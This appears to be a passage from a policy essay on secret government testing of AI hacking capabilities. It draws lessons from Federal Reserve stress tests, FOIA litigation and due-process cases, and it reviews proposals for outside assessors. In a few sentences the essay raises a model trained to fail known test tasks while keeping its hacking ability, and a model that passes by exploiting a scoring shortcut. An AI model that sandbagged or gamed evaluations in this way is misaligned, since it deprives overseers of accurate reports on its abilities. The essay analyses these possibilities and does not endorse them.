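(starting ratio − lowest projected ratio) + (four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)

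If a bank's ratio fell from 13% to 8% in the invented recession and its planned dividends came to 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer would be 5.5%.

In June 2024 the Fed set a buffer of 6.4% for the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The Fed adds the buffer to a 4.5% minimum for every bank and a surcharge for the largest and most complex banks. Goldman Sachs (2024) announced that its total requirement would be 13.9%, which implies a surcharge of 3%.

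A bank whose capital ratio drops below its total requirement faces automatic limits on bonuses and on payments to shareholders (Federal Reserve, 2024). The requirement can affect a bank long before that happens. Goldman bought back $3.5 billion of its shares in the second quarter of 2024, but in July it said it would buy fewer because of its larger capital buffer, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman to curb buybacks after stress test requires more capital* (2024).

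### What the banks already knew

Even while the Fed kept its models private, it told banks far more about its stress tests than AI developers are known to have learned about the NSA's test. It published the recession scenario, the formula for the buffer and each bank's result. In 2013 it explained how it designs scenarios, and in 2019 it began publishing more about how the models worked, including the main variables in each.

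The banks did not have the full equations or the coefficients, the numbers that determine how much each variable matters. A bank might know that house prices affected its projected mortgage losses but not how much they would rise if prices fell another 5%. In the hypothetical Larkfield case, this would be like publishing the tasks, the threshold and the result but only a rough description of the scoring rule.

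The timing of the test also limited how banks could use this information. The Fed released the scenario by mid-February but applied it to most of a bank's business as it stood on the previous 31 December. By the time a bank saw the scenario, it was too late to improve its result by selling the loans that would do badly.

### The case for private models

Barr argued in his 2025 speech that publishing the models would be like giving out exam questions in advance. A bank that prepares only for a known test may not be ready for a real crisis, which comes without warning.

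His main worry is that banks would game the test. Suppose a bank can lend $10 billion to owners of either offices or warehouses, and the Fed's model projects a 6% loss on both in the test's recession. The bank's own analysts expect a 10% loss on the office loans, which pay more interest. If the bank knows the model, it can choose the office loans and earn more. It would expect to lose $1 billion in such a recession, but it wouldn't need more capital because the Fed would still project a loss of $600 million.

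Other banks could read the same model and make the same choice. They would then all hold too many office loans, and a fall in office rents would hurt them all at once. Barr also expects banks to spend less on their own risk analysis and manage their business to suit the Fed's models. He calls the result a "model monoculture" (Barr 2025, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*). If the Fed's economists overlooked a danger, fewer people at the banks would be looking for it.

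Barr has two further objections to asking for public comments. The process is slow, so the Fed might leave an outdated model in place. Banks also have good reason to complain only about the parts of a model that raise their requirements. If the Fed fixed only what banks complained about, requirements would fall a little with each round of comments.

### The banks' case

Banks complained that their requirements moved up and down for reasons they couldn't discover. Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, said the 2024 increase didn't seem to reflect the bank's progress in reducing its losses under stress, which the Fed had recognised in the previous three tests. A bank in this position would want to know whether the cause was its own business, a harsher scenario, a change in the models or a mistake.

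On 24 December 2024, two national banking associations, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio groups sued the Fed over its stress tests, but did not ask the court to end them. They wanted the public to be able to comment on the tests' design (Bloomberg Government, *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted*, 2024). They also asked the court to declare the models and scenarios for 2024, 2025 and 2026 unlawful (Van Voris and Levitt, *Bank groups sue Fed over stress tests, seeking transparency*).

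The groups relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires a federal agency to publish a draft of a binding rule and consider comments before adopting it. Nobody could work out a bank's buffer without the models, so they argued that the Fed was making binding rules in secret.

They also argued, as quoted in Banking Dive, that banks hold extra capital to guard against the volatility of the undisclosed models, and so have less to lend to small businesses. A bank that expects a buffer of 5% but fears 6.4% may keep enough capital for the higher figure. If the Fed wants banks to hold more capital as protection against failure, it can raise the requirement openly instead of relying on their uncertainty.

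### Goldman asks the Fed to reconsider

A bank has 15 days to ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider its capital buffer. Goldman was notified of its buffer on 26 June 2024 and sent its request on 11 July, the last possible day. The Fed normally answers within 30 days, but Goldman asked it to suspend that deadline until 24 August. The Fed's *Response to request for reconsideration* (2024) came on 23 August, 58 days after the notice.

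Goldman made four arguments about the model that projects a bank's income and running costs:

| Goldman's argument | The Fed's answer |
|---|---|
| Write-downs from selling businesses, including its GreenSky platform, should not affect projected costs | Accepted |
| Nor should write-downs on certain investments | Accepted |
| The model gives too much weight to recent revenue | Rejected |
| Total assets are a poor guide to future running costs | Rejected |

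The arguments that succeeded were about data. Goldman had sold businesses and recorded one-off losses, and the Fed had fed these losses into a model that projects future costs partly from past ones. The model was in effect treating the losses as a sign of costs to come. The Fed corrected the inputs and cut the buffer:

| | June 2024 | After reconsideration |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for every bank | 4.5% | 4.5% |
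| Stress capital buffer | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Surcharge | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Total requirement | 13.9% | 13.7% |

A cut of 0.2 percentage points frees $200 million for every $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. The lower figure took effect on 1 October, so Goldman never had to meet the higher one.

Goldman could spot this mistake without the Fed's equations because it knew its own accounts. The other two arguments were about how the Fed had built the model, and there the reviewers asked only whether the model had worked as the Fed intended and within its published policies. A bank could therefore successfully challenge how the Fed applied its model, but not how well the Fed had designed it.

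Although the Fed rejected the arguments, it responded to them by telling its staff to look for improvements to the income model and, in future, to send every bank its projected ratio for all nine quarters. Goldman had complained that it couldn't see these quarterly figures. They show a bank when its losses occur, which gives it a better chance of finding the cause.

The reviewers had not developed the models, but they were Fed experts, so the review was not independent of the Fed. The Fed refused Goldman a hearing, saying that its staff had already met the bank twice and that no important facts remained in dispute.

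Banks had lost all eight earlier appeals since 2020, according to Risk.net's *What Goldman’s appeal victory means for Fed stress tests*. Those appeals may have been weak, or the banks may have found it too hard to prove errors in models they couldn't see. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as head of supervision, took the banks' side and said the programme had lacked "any meaningful appeals process" (Volkova, in *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*).

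The Fed modified Morgan Stanley's requirement in September 2025. Barr supported the change, but added in *Statement on Morgan Stanley's Modified Capital Requirement* (2025) that he looked forward to the Fed also adjusting requirements that were too low. No bank will ask for a higher requirement, just as Larkfield would not appeal against a wrongful pass.

### The Fed publishes its models

On 23 December 2024, the day before the groups sued, the Fed announced that it would ask for comments on its models and scenarios, giving changes in administrative law as a reason. Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (December 2024)* (2024) reads the announcement as an acknowledgement of some of the concerns in the lawsuit, though Gibson Dunn represents the groups. The groups later asked for a ruling by 31 October 2025. On 24 October, the Fed published the models, with their equations, coefficients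 and known limitations, and its reasons for choosing them over alternatives.

The Fed expected academics and financial analysts to comment as well as banks, and argued that their comments would improve the models. It also said that banks could plan more easily and investors could better judge a bank's risks.

In February 2026 the Fed delayed new buffer requirements until 2027, keeping the existing ones in place, so that it could correct any faults that commenters found. Barr voted against the delay because it left banks with buffers based on outdated information about their risks (Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*).

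The Fed's board adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The table compares them with the earlier arrangement.

| Part of the test | Before the reforms | Under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recession scenario | Published in final form | Published in draft for comment each year |
| Models | General descriptions and main variables | Full documentation, with public comment on important changes |
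| Buffer | Based on the latest test | Based on the average of the last two tests, from 2028 |

TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, adds that banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year. The Fed will count whichever shock causes the bank larger losses. That may make the test harder to game, since a bank that protects itself against one shock could still do badly in the other.

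The Fed expects the reforms to cut year-to-year swings in the requirements by about half. Averaging two consecutive years' results could achieve this without any disclosure. Each new result replaces the one from two years earlier, so the average moves by only half the difference between them. If the results vary independently from year to year, the typical change in the average is exactly half the typical change in the results. A regulator could therefore make a secret test less erratic, but the people it tested still couldn't check their scores.

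### Has disclosure weakened the test?

It's too early to tell how disclosure will affect the tests. All 32 banks stayed above their minimum requirements in the 2026 test, and their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points (Federal Reserve (2026)). But the Fed mostly used its 2025 models, and the results had no effect on requirements, which were frozen. One of the Fed's governors acknowledged that publishing the scenario early might encourage banks to rearrange their balance sheets, but said the freeze had reduced this risk, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. The 2027 test will be the first to set requirements using models that banks have read in full.

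The best evidence of gaming comes from the years when the models were private. In the late 2010s some banks bought "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. But the contracts were short-term, and would have become too expensive to renew as a real recession developed.

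This episode supports Barr's view that banks will exploit what they know about a test. Keeping the models private didn't stop the banks, because they only had to guess that the Fed's scenario would again be a deep recession. Supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges, so the Fed has ways to respond to gaming besides keeping its models private.

Barr's other example is the supervisory stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big government-sponsored mortgage companies. Before the 2008 crisis, the test had become formulaic and missed the growing risks, with disastrous results. The example supports his warning about outdated models better than it supports his warning about gaming.

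Barr also objected that the Fed was making its models more lenient while it published them. He said the proposed changes to the models for loans, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Fed said changes to its income model would largely offset the increase. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the new income model relies partly on estimates from the banking industry, which banks could make more optimistic.

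If he's right, the Fed's own choices will weaken the test, whether or not any bank games it. Publication at least lets outside economists check his claim. They can't yet check how much gaming to expect, because the Fed accepted that it would increase but, as Barr complained, did not estimate by how much.

Outside economists could also correct the bias Barr expects in the comments by pointing out where the models are too lenient. But banks and their trade groups have much more money at stake and can afford to write more. For example, SIFMA and other trade groups sent one letter about the scenarios and another about the models (SIFMA, 2026).

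### How far the comparison with AI goes

Barr's argument about gaming applies to a hacking test too, since Larkfield wants a low score just as a bank wants low projected losses. The argument may be stronger for the hacking test, because a model trained to fail the known tasks would keep its hacking ability. A bank that games the test still has to report its real loans to the Fed, whose supervisors can examine them in other ways.

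The security argument for keeping hacking tests secret doesn't apply to bank stress tests, because an equation for mortgage losses doesn't help a criminal rob a bank. Publishing the equation may lead banks to take risks they shouldn't, but the Fed can change the model the next year. An attacker who has copied a published hacking task still has it after the test changes. The Fed's experience is therefore weak support for publishing the NSA's tasks. It is more relevant to disclosing the formula, the deadlines and the developer's own result, since banks received the equivalent information even when the Fed's models were private.

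The Fed's models are calculations, so the same data and scenario should give the same answer each time, and a bank with the full documentation can check much of the arithmetic. An AI model's score, by contrast, varies by chance, so Larkfield would need the transcripts as well as the full scoring rule to check its result.

Barr would have kept the models private by separating the stress test from the capital requirement. Under his plan, the Fed would set capital buffers by published regulation and use the test mainly to inform supervisors and the public. He argued that the Fed would not need comments on its models because they would no longer determine how much capital a bank had to hold. He accepted that the buffers would match each bank's risks less closely, and would have let the Fed set individual requirements in exceptional cases.

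A government could treat AI models similarly. It might ask for 30 days' early access to every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and use a classified test only to decide which defences to strengthen during that time. A developer could then tell from the published rule whether its model was covered. But the rule would also cover some harmless models and miss any dangerous model trained with less computing power.

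## Suing for the rules and contesting decisions based on classified evidence

The banking groups that sued the Federal Reserve argued that it was making binding rules in secret. That argument is harder to use against Executive Order 14409 because its scheme is formally voluntary. Anyone who wants to read the framework can request it under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agencies refuse, but that lawsuit can't lift a restriction on a model. To do that, the restricted developer can ask a court to overturn the decision, and it might win without ever seeing the test.

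### Protect Democracy asks for the framework

On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS). The group requested the framework's full text and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate the repair of software flaws. It also asked for the companies involved in each and the legal authority for each.

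Protect Democracy did not send the request to the NSA, and its *Complaint* (2026) states that it is not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Even if the suit fully succeeded, the public might learn how a developer submits a model and who gets early access, but not what score makes a model covered.

The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for the records. BIS and the Treasury did not answer the request for faster treatment within the ten days the law allows, and the science office asked Protect Democracy to send its request another way. On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four in a federal court in Washington and asked for the records by 30 September.

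Courts rarely order agencies to hurry, so Protect Democracy had to show that late disclosure would be almost worthless. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), it argued that new models were already passing through the review under rules that outsiders could not examine in time to matter. It also pointed out that legal protections for companies that share cybersecurity information would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them. That deadline mattered for GOLD EAGLE, but the argument about new models applies to the framework whether or not Congress renews the protections.

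The science office soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) published images of some of them on 15 September in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Nearly everything of substance was redacted, but the pages showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

In a joint report to the court that day, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, GOLD EAGLE's terms, the documents identifying trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes. The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But on 30 October the National Cyber Director's office, answering for all four agencies, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It had to list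 them in an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

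Outsiders can learn a little from this list. The framework is only seven pages long, so it may leave many details to officials. The messages about partners began more than a month before officials finished the framework, which fits Sam Altman's complaint in June about the government picking OpenAI's customers. The only record the government identified on legal authority is a draft written nine days before Trump signed the order. Either the agencies have no separate legal analysis of the framework, or their search didn't find one.

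By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold these records.

### Classified records and records an agency prefers to keep

An agency doesn't have to announce everything it writes, but if someone requests an unclassified document, the agency can withhold it only under one of the Act's nine exemptions. Even then, it must release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another records case. A judge can order the agency to release records it has wrongly withheld.

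Exemption 1 covers classified records. The agency must show that officials classified the record properly under the executive order on classification, and that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Judges can check this themselves and read the document privately, but they usually accept a detailed and plausible explanation from the agency. FOIA Advisor summarises a ruling that let BIS withhold proposals to add foreign companies to its export blacklist. BIS had identified specific harms, such as revealing what American intelligence agencies could collect and whom they were watching.

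The administration may have trouble showing that all seven pages of the framework are properly classified. In August an official implied to Axios that the framework was unclassified, but in October the government claimed Exemption 1 for it. The official may have been speaking loosely, and an anonymous remark to a reporter doesn't bind the government. Some passages may have been classified from the start. Officials may also have classified the document after Protect Democracy requested it. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, permits that only if a senior official takes part in or directs the decision.

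The government also showed the framework to invited companies on 4 August. If the attendees had no security clearances, the government would struggle to argue that the whole document was classified at the time. Nobody has reported whether they had clearances.

Exemption 3 applies when another law forbids disclosure. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government. That law doesn't obviously cover officials' seven-page description of a review process. But the exemption could matter a lot, because the judge in the BIS case thought an agency need not separate out the harmless parts of a record covered by Exemption 3. If the judge in Protect Democracy's case agreed, and accepted that the exemption applied, the agencies could withhold even the address to which developers send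 their questions.

In *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), a case about intelligence records summarised by the Justice Department, exemptions 1 and 3 both depended in practice on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. By that standard, the government might be able to keep secret how the NSA tests a model, but would find it hard to withhold a deadline for the NSA's reply.

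Exemption 5 protects some internal advice, normally discussions before a decision, so it's a weak reason to withhold a finished policy that officials have already shown to companies. It's a much stronger reason to withhold the draft executive order, especially since the government also claims the presidential communications privilege. Courts have treated that privilege as harder to overcome than the others, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. In a separate case about a legal memo on boat strikes, a judge rejected the government's other two privilege claims this autumn but was still considering the presidential one.

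The government's case for withholding is probably strongest for the messages about trusted partners. It says it drew the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, and Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. A list of the hospitals and banks with early access to a hacking model would also be useful to thieves. But the government could release the criteria for choosing partners without releasing their names.

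### The wind farms near a Navy range

A developer that wants to contest a decision would probably start with *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese citizens. In March 2012 it bought four companies that held the rights to build small wind farms in Oregon, in and near restricted airspace that the US Navy used for training. Ralls moved one of the sites at the Navy's request.

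The Committee on Foreign Investment, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. Ralls told the committee about its purchase only after completing it. The committee ordered Ralls to stop construction, and in September 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies and remove its equipment. Neither the committee nor Obama told Ralls what evidence they had relied on.

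The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, which generally means fair procedure. The D.C. Circuit held unanimously in July 2014 that Obama's order had violated this right. Ralls had owned the companies under state law as soon as it completed the purchase, so it was entitled to:

- notice of the decision the government was about to take;
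- the unclassified evidence behind it;
- a chance to rebut that evidence.

The government replied that Ralls had already been able to make its case by submitting a long notice, giving a presentation and answering questions. The court found this inadequate because Ralls didn't know what worried the officials. If it had known, it might have corrected a factual mistake or offered to move more turbines.

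Ralls was not entitled to the classified evidence, or to an account of Obama's thinking on sensitive questions. The court accepted that the government might reach the same result after following a fair procedure. It didn't decide whether the wind farms were dangerous, and no court ever did, because Ralls settled with the government in 2015.

### What Ralls would give a developer

Suppose officials use some legal power outside Executive Order 14409 to forbid Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, from selling its model. They do so because the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, though one of those successes is doubtful.

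Larkfield would have a good argument that it was owed the same three things as Ralls, because it owns its model and has contracts with customers. If the memo on the doubtful attempt were unclassified, Larkfield could learn that the case against its model depended on that attempt and submit evidence about it, such as its own record of how the model behaves in similar networks. It could also offer a remedy, such as a new safeguard. Larkfield's argument would be weaker against an order that stopped only foreign sales, because the Supreme Court has held since 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with other countries.

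If the office had classified the whole file, *Ralls* might entitle Larkfield to little more than notice and a chance to respond without seeing the evidence. In *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2004), the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation of two Saudi pilots' American licences on the basis of evidence that the judges read but the pilots never saw. The court assumed without deciding that the pilots, who lived abroad, had constitutional rights, so an American company might be entitled to more protection. But a judge reading the file alone could easily miss a faulty scoring rule that a Larkfield engineer would notice.

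A developer in California might do better, because the state is under a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2011), the court held that the Treasury should have considered giving an Islamic charity an unclassified summary of the secret evidence, or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see it. Larkfield might learn from such a summary that the office counted an attempt in which the model had used an unplanned shortcut, but not what the flaw was. The charity still lost its challenge to the designation, because the court thought a fairer procedure would not have changed the result.

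### A voluntary scheme and a decision without legal force

If a company challenged being labelled "covered" under Executive Order 14409, the government would say that it had taken nothing away from the company, an obstacle Ralls did not face. Obama ordered Ralls to sell its property, whereas the NSA director would only be telling Larkfield that its model had crossed a threshold, and Larkfield could legally release the model the next day.

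Challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act have a similar requirement, that the agency's action be final. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that an action is normally final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. A letter stating that a model is "covered" could meet the first condition, since the director may have nothing left to decide. It probably fails the second, because the order rules out a mandatory licence.

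Larkfield could answer that the scheme is voluntary in name only, citing *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). In that case, a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship, even though distributors were technically free to ignore the commission.

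The warning that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress in July would help Larkfield make this argument. But *Bantam Books* was about free speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. Larkfield would also need evidence that officials had threatened it, not just a general fear of annoying them.

Larkfield could sue more easily if the government followed the designation with a binding restriction, such as the export controls on Anthropic's models in June. It could then challenge the restriction and dispute the test as part of the case. However, the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so Larkfield would have to argue that officials had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave them. It would be harder to win just by showing that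 they had misread the evidence.

### Section 5(c) and judicial deference

Section 5(c) of the White House order rules out lawsuits based on the order alone, but it is unlikely to block a claim of unfair procedure, since even an act of Congress has failed to do so. In *Ralls*, the D.C. Circuit heard such a claim although the statute exempted the president's decisions on foreign purchases from judicial review.

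Judges' reluctance to overrule officials on national security is a bigger problem. The D.C. Circuit ruled on what procedure the president owed Ralls, but it didn't question his judgement about the Navy range. A judge would probably be just as reluctant to rule that three successes out of ten should not count as dangerous. Larkfield would have a better chance with a complaint that didn't require the judge to assess the danger, such as a claim that the office had tested the wrong version of the model.

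The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security. Judges sometimes dismiss a whole case if neither side can argue it properly without the secret evidence. A claim that the test's tasks are broken would be especially vulnerable to dismissal, since the tasks themselves are secret. Larkfield could still argue that it had received no notice.

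Ralls waited almost 22 months from Obama's order to the appeal ruling, but a restriction on a model may end within weeks. Courts normally drop a case when there is nothing left to decide, but they make an exception for disputes that end too soon for a court to resolve and are likely to happen again to the same company. The D.C. Circuit used that exception in *Ralls* to let the claims about the committee's temporary order proceed. A developer that releases a new model every few months could make a good case for it too.

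### Anthropic's two supply-chain lawsuits

Anthropic has recently shown how quickly a company can get into court, in a dispute that had nothing to do with a capability test. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon made the designation under two different laws, which have different routes to court, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, give the results:

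| | Federal court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military code | Section 4713 of the public contracts code |
| First ruling for Anthropic | 26 March, temporary block | None reported |
| Final ruling | 27 August, Anthropic won | 25 September, Anthropic lost |
| Effect | The Pentagon can't enforce this designation, or Hegseth's order that contractors stop doing business with Anthropic | The Pentagon can keep removing Anthropic's products from its own systems |

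The California judge found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, as well as the Administrative Procedure Act. The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation a month later. The results don't directly conflict, because the courts applied different laws to different consequences. Anthropic kept its business with defence contractors but could not make the Pentagon use its products.

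The temporary block came after 17 days, within the 30 days of early access in Executive Order 14409. A developer with strong evidence can therefore get help from a court before the early access period ends. But Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions publicly, and those decisions immediately affected contracts. The NSA could designate Larkfield's model in a private letter with no legal effect, based on a score that Larkfield had never seen. Neither of Anthropic's cases shows how a judge would treat such a designation.

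The D.C. Circuit's ruling is also a warning that a court can stop officials from punishing a company's other customers and still let the government choose what it buys. Larkfield might find it hard to challenge the loss of federal contracts if that were the only consequence of refusing to take part in the NSA's test.

### Special advocates in Britain

British courts can hold closed hearings when one side can't see the evidence. The judge excludes the person challenging the government and their lawyers, but a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, stays to represent that person's interests. Parliament created this role in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 allowed closed hearings in civil cases generally.

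The special advocate can argue for disclosing some of the evidence and can challenge the rest. But after reading the secret material, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with the excluded person without the court's permission. Larkfield's advocate could read the record of the doubtful third attempt but couldn't ask the company's engineers whether the model had cheated.

Special advocates have been among the procedure's strongest critics. In 2011 dozens of them told the British government that closed hearings were inherently unfair. They have complained that they can't take proper instructions and have little practical ability to call witnesses. The difficulty in calling witnesses would matter a great deal in a dispute about an AI test, because a barrister without a technical expert might read all ten transcripts and not notice that the scoring code accepted a shortcut.

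Courts have reduced the unfairness in some cases. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates. Two years later the new Supreme Court refused to extend this to an immigration officer who had sued for discrimination after losing his security clearance. Courts would probably treat a company that had lost a month's sales more like the officer than like someone confined to their home.

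A company can still win. The British Treasury banned Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, from the country's financial markets in 2009 over its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court held a closed hearing in 2013 but later decided it had been unnecessary. The court ruled for Bank Mellat because the Treasury had given the bank no chance to respond before the ban and had not justified treating it differently from other Iranian banks. As in *Ralls*, the bank could make those arguments without seeing any secret evidence.

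American courts have no general equivalent of the special advocate in civil cases, though lawyers with clearances have read classified evidence on behalf of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. An American judge who reads the NSA's file privately may hear only the government's explanation of it. A special advocate would improve on that, even with the restrictions.

### What a developer could win, and what a researcher could

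A developer facing a binding restriction has a realistic chance of getting notice, the unclassified reasons and time to respond. It might also get the restriction suspended while the case continues, as Anthropic did. If the developer wins, the court will usually order officials to make the decision again by a fair procedure, and they may reach the same result. The developer probably won't get to see the test tasks, and it may not be able to sue at all if officials have only labelled its model "covered".

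A researcher who thinks the NSA's test is badly designed can't rely on *Ralls*, because the government hasn't taken any of the researcher's property. Federal courts also require plaintiffs to show that the decision harmed them personally, and a professional interest in good tests is not enough. A customer that lost access to a model has a better claim, which is why Legion LegalTech could at least try to challenge the June export controls.

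A records request has no such requirement. Anyone can make one for any reason, so a researcher has the same right to the framework as Larkfield. The researcher might obtain the procedure, the deadlines and perhaps the criteria for choosing partners, and could use them to show that the scheme has no way to correct a mistake. A rival developer could use the same information to plan its next release.

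Neither route would much help someone who believes the NSA has wrongly passed a dangerous model. A hospital that fears an attack would struggle to show harm before an attack happens, and if it asks for the test results, the government can withhold them as classified.

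## Proposals for checking a secret test from outside

A court can make the government explain a decision, but it will rarely let a developer or researcher see a classified task. Several people have proposed other checks. Some proposals would give the tasks to an outside assessor with security clearance, and others would make it harder for officials to change the test unnoticed.

### Research centres as assessors

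In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centres run the classified test. Universities, nonprofits or other contractors manage these centres. Liu names four centres with experience of classified work: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA).

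If Larkfield volunteered its model, the process would be:

1. The departments write the tasks and set the threshold, as they do now.
2. The Department of War assigns the model to a centre, and Larkfield gives the centre direct access.
3. The centre runs the test on isolated computers and keeps the full logs and the version of the code.
4. The centre sends the department a classified report with its methods, results and the limits of the test. For each standard, it reports that the model "exceeds threshold" or "does not exceed threshold", or that the result is "undetermined".
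5. The NSA director reads the report and decides whether the model is covered.

The centre would be well placed to catch a broken task or a bad scoring rule, because its engineers could read the logs of the doubtful third attempt. A judge or a special advocate could also use the logs later. But Liu would let the departments set the threshold and doesn't propose giving Larkfield a copy of the report.

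The "undetermined" verdict could help officials see that ten attempts are too few. Suppose the centre used it whenever the 95% confidence range included a 30% success rate. With ten attempts, every result from zero to six successes would be undetermined, including Larkfield's three. With a hundred attempts, only results from 21 to 39 successes would be. The director could still designate a model on an undetermined result.

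Liu's precedent is FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud computing services for federal use. Outside assessors test a service's security and write a report, and a government official decides whether to accept the risk. But cloud companies can read the security standards, so they can dispute an assessor's findings more easily than Larkfield could.

The Federation of American Scientists memo estimates that the centres would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. Even the low estimate is double CAISI's whole budget. At 15 to 30 evaluations a year, the cost after the first year would be $0.7–3.3 million per evaluation. Liu describes the figures as a starting point and suggests a one-year pilot if the money isn't available. Liu also accepts that coordination between the centres and the agencies would take extra time. The delay might be small if the centre's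 test replaced the NSA's, but could be weeks if the NSA insisted on repeating it.

### Who pays the assessor?

Liu argues that the centres have no stake in the result, because AI developers don't fund them and their agreements with the government restrict outside work. This is a good reason to doubt that Larkfield could buy a low score. But the centres might still overlook the government's mistakes, since they are "dependent on federal support", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026).

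The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's centres in 2022. Its report, *Defense Research Centers*, lists the NSA's research directorate as the main sponsor of the IDA centre. An office elsewhere in the Defense Department sponsors the other three. A main sponsor approves all of a centre's work, assesses its performance every year, and reviews at least every five years whether the government still needs it. If the IDA centre reported that the NSA's test was badly designed, it would be criticising the agency that decides how much work it gets.

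The centres' engineers could still do honest work, and the centres' reputation for objectivity is a large part of why the Pentagon uses them. GAO's *Federal Research* found conflict-of-interest policies at the Pentagon centres it reviewed, but those were study and analysis centres, and none of Liu's four is in that category. Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still be better than the NSA checking itself. That's probably right for the three centres with another sponsor, but much less convincing for the IDA centre.

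A different sponsor would help. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre under the Commerce Department to work on measuring and evaluating AI models. The centre would not depend on NSA money, but Commerce imposed the June export controls on Anthropic and might have its own decisions to defend.

Someone other than the NSA could also choose the assessor. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would assign accredited auditors to AI developers and pay the auditors from industry fees. They want to stop developers from choosing friendly auditors. Assigning assessors this way could stop the NSA from sending every model to the centre it sponsors.

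Any of these assessors could miss unequal treatment, because each might see only a few models. CBS News notes that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether they took part. Larkfield therefore can't find out whether the director applied the same threshold to its rivals. GAO could compare the files if its staff had access to them, but Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, notes that the order gives GAO no role and doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Secrecy can limit GAO too. Its 2022 review left out the document justifying the IDA centre's contract because that document is classified.

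### Criteria for early access

Liu's second recommendation is that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after inviting public comments. An organisation might have to show that:

- it does important work for critical infrastructure and has a specific use for the model;
- it can keep the model secure;
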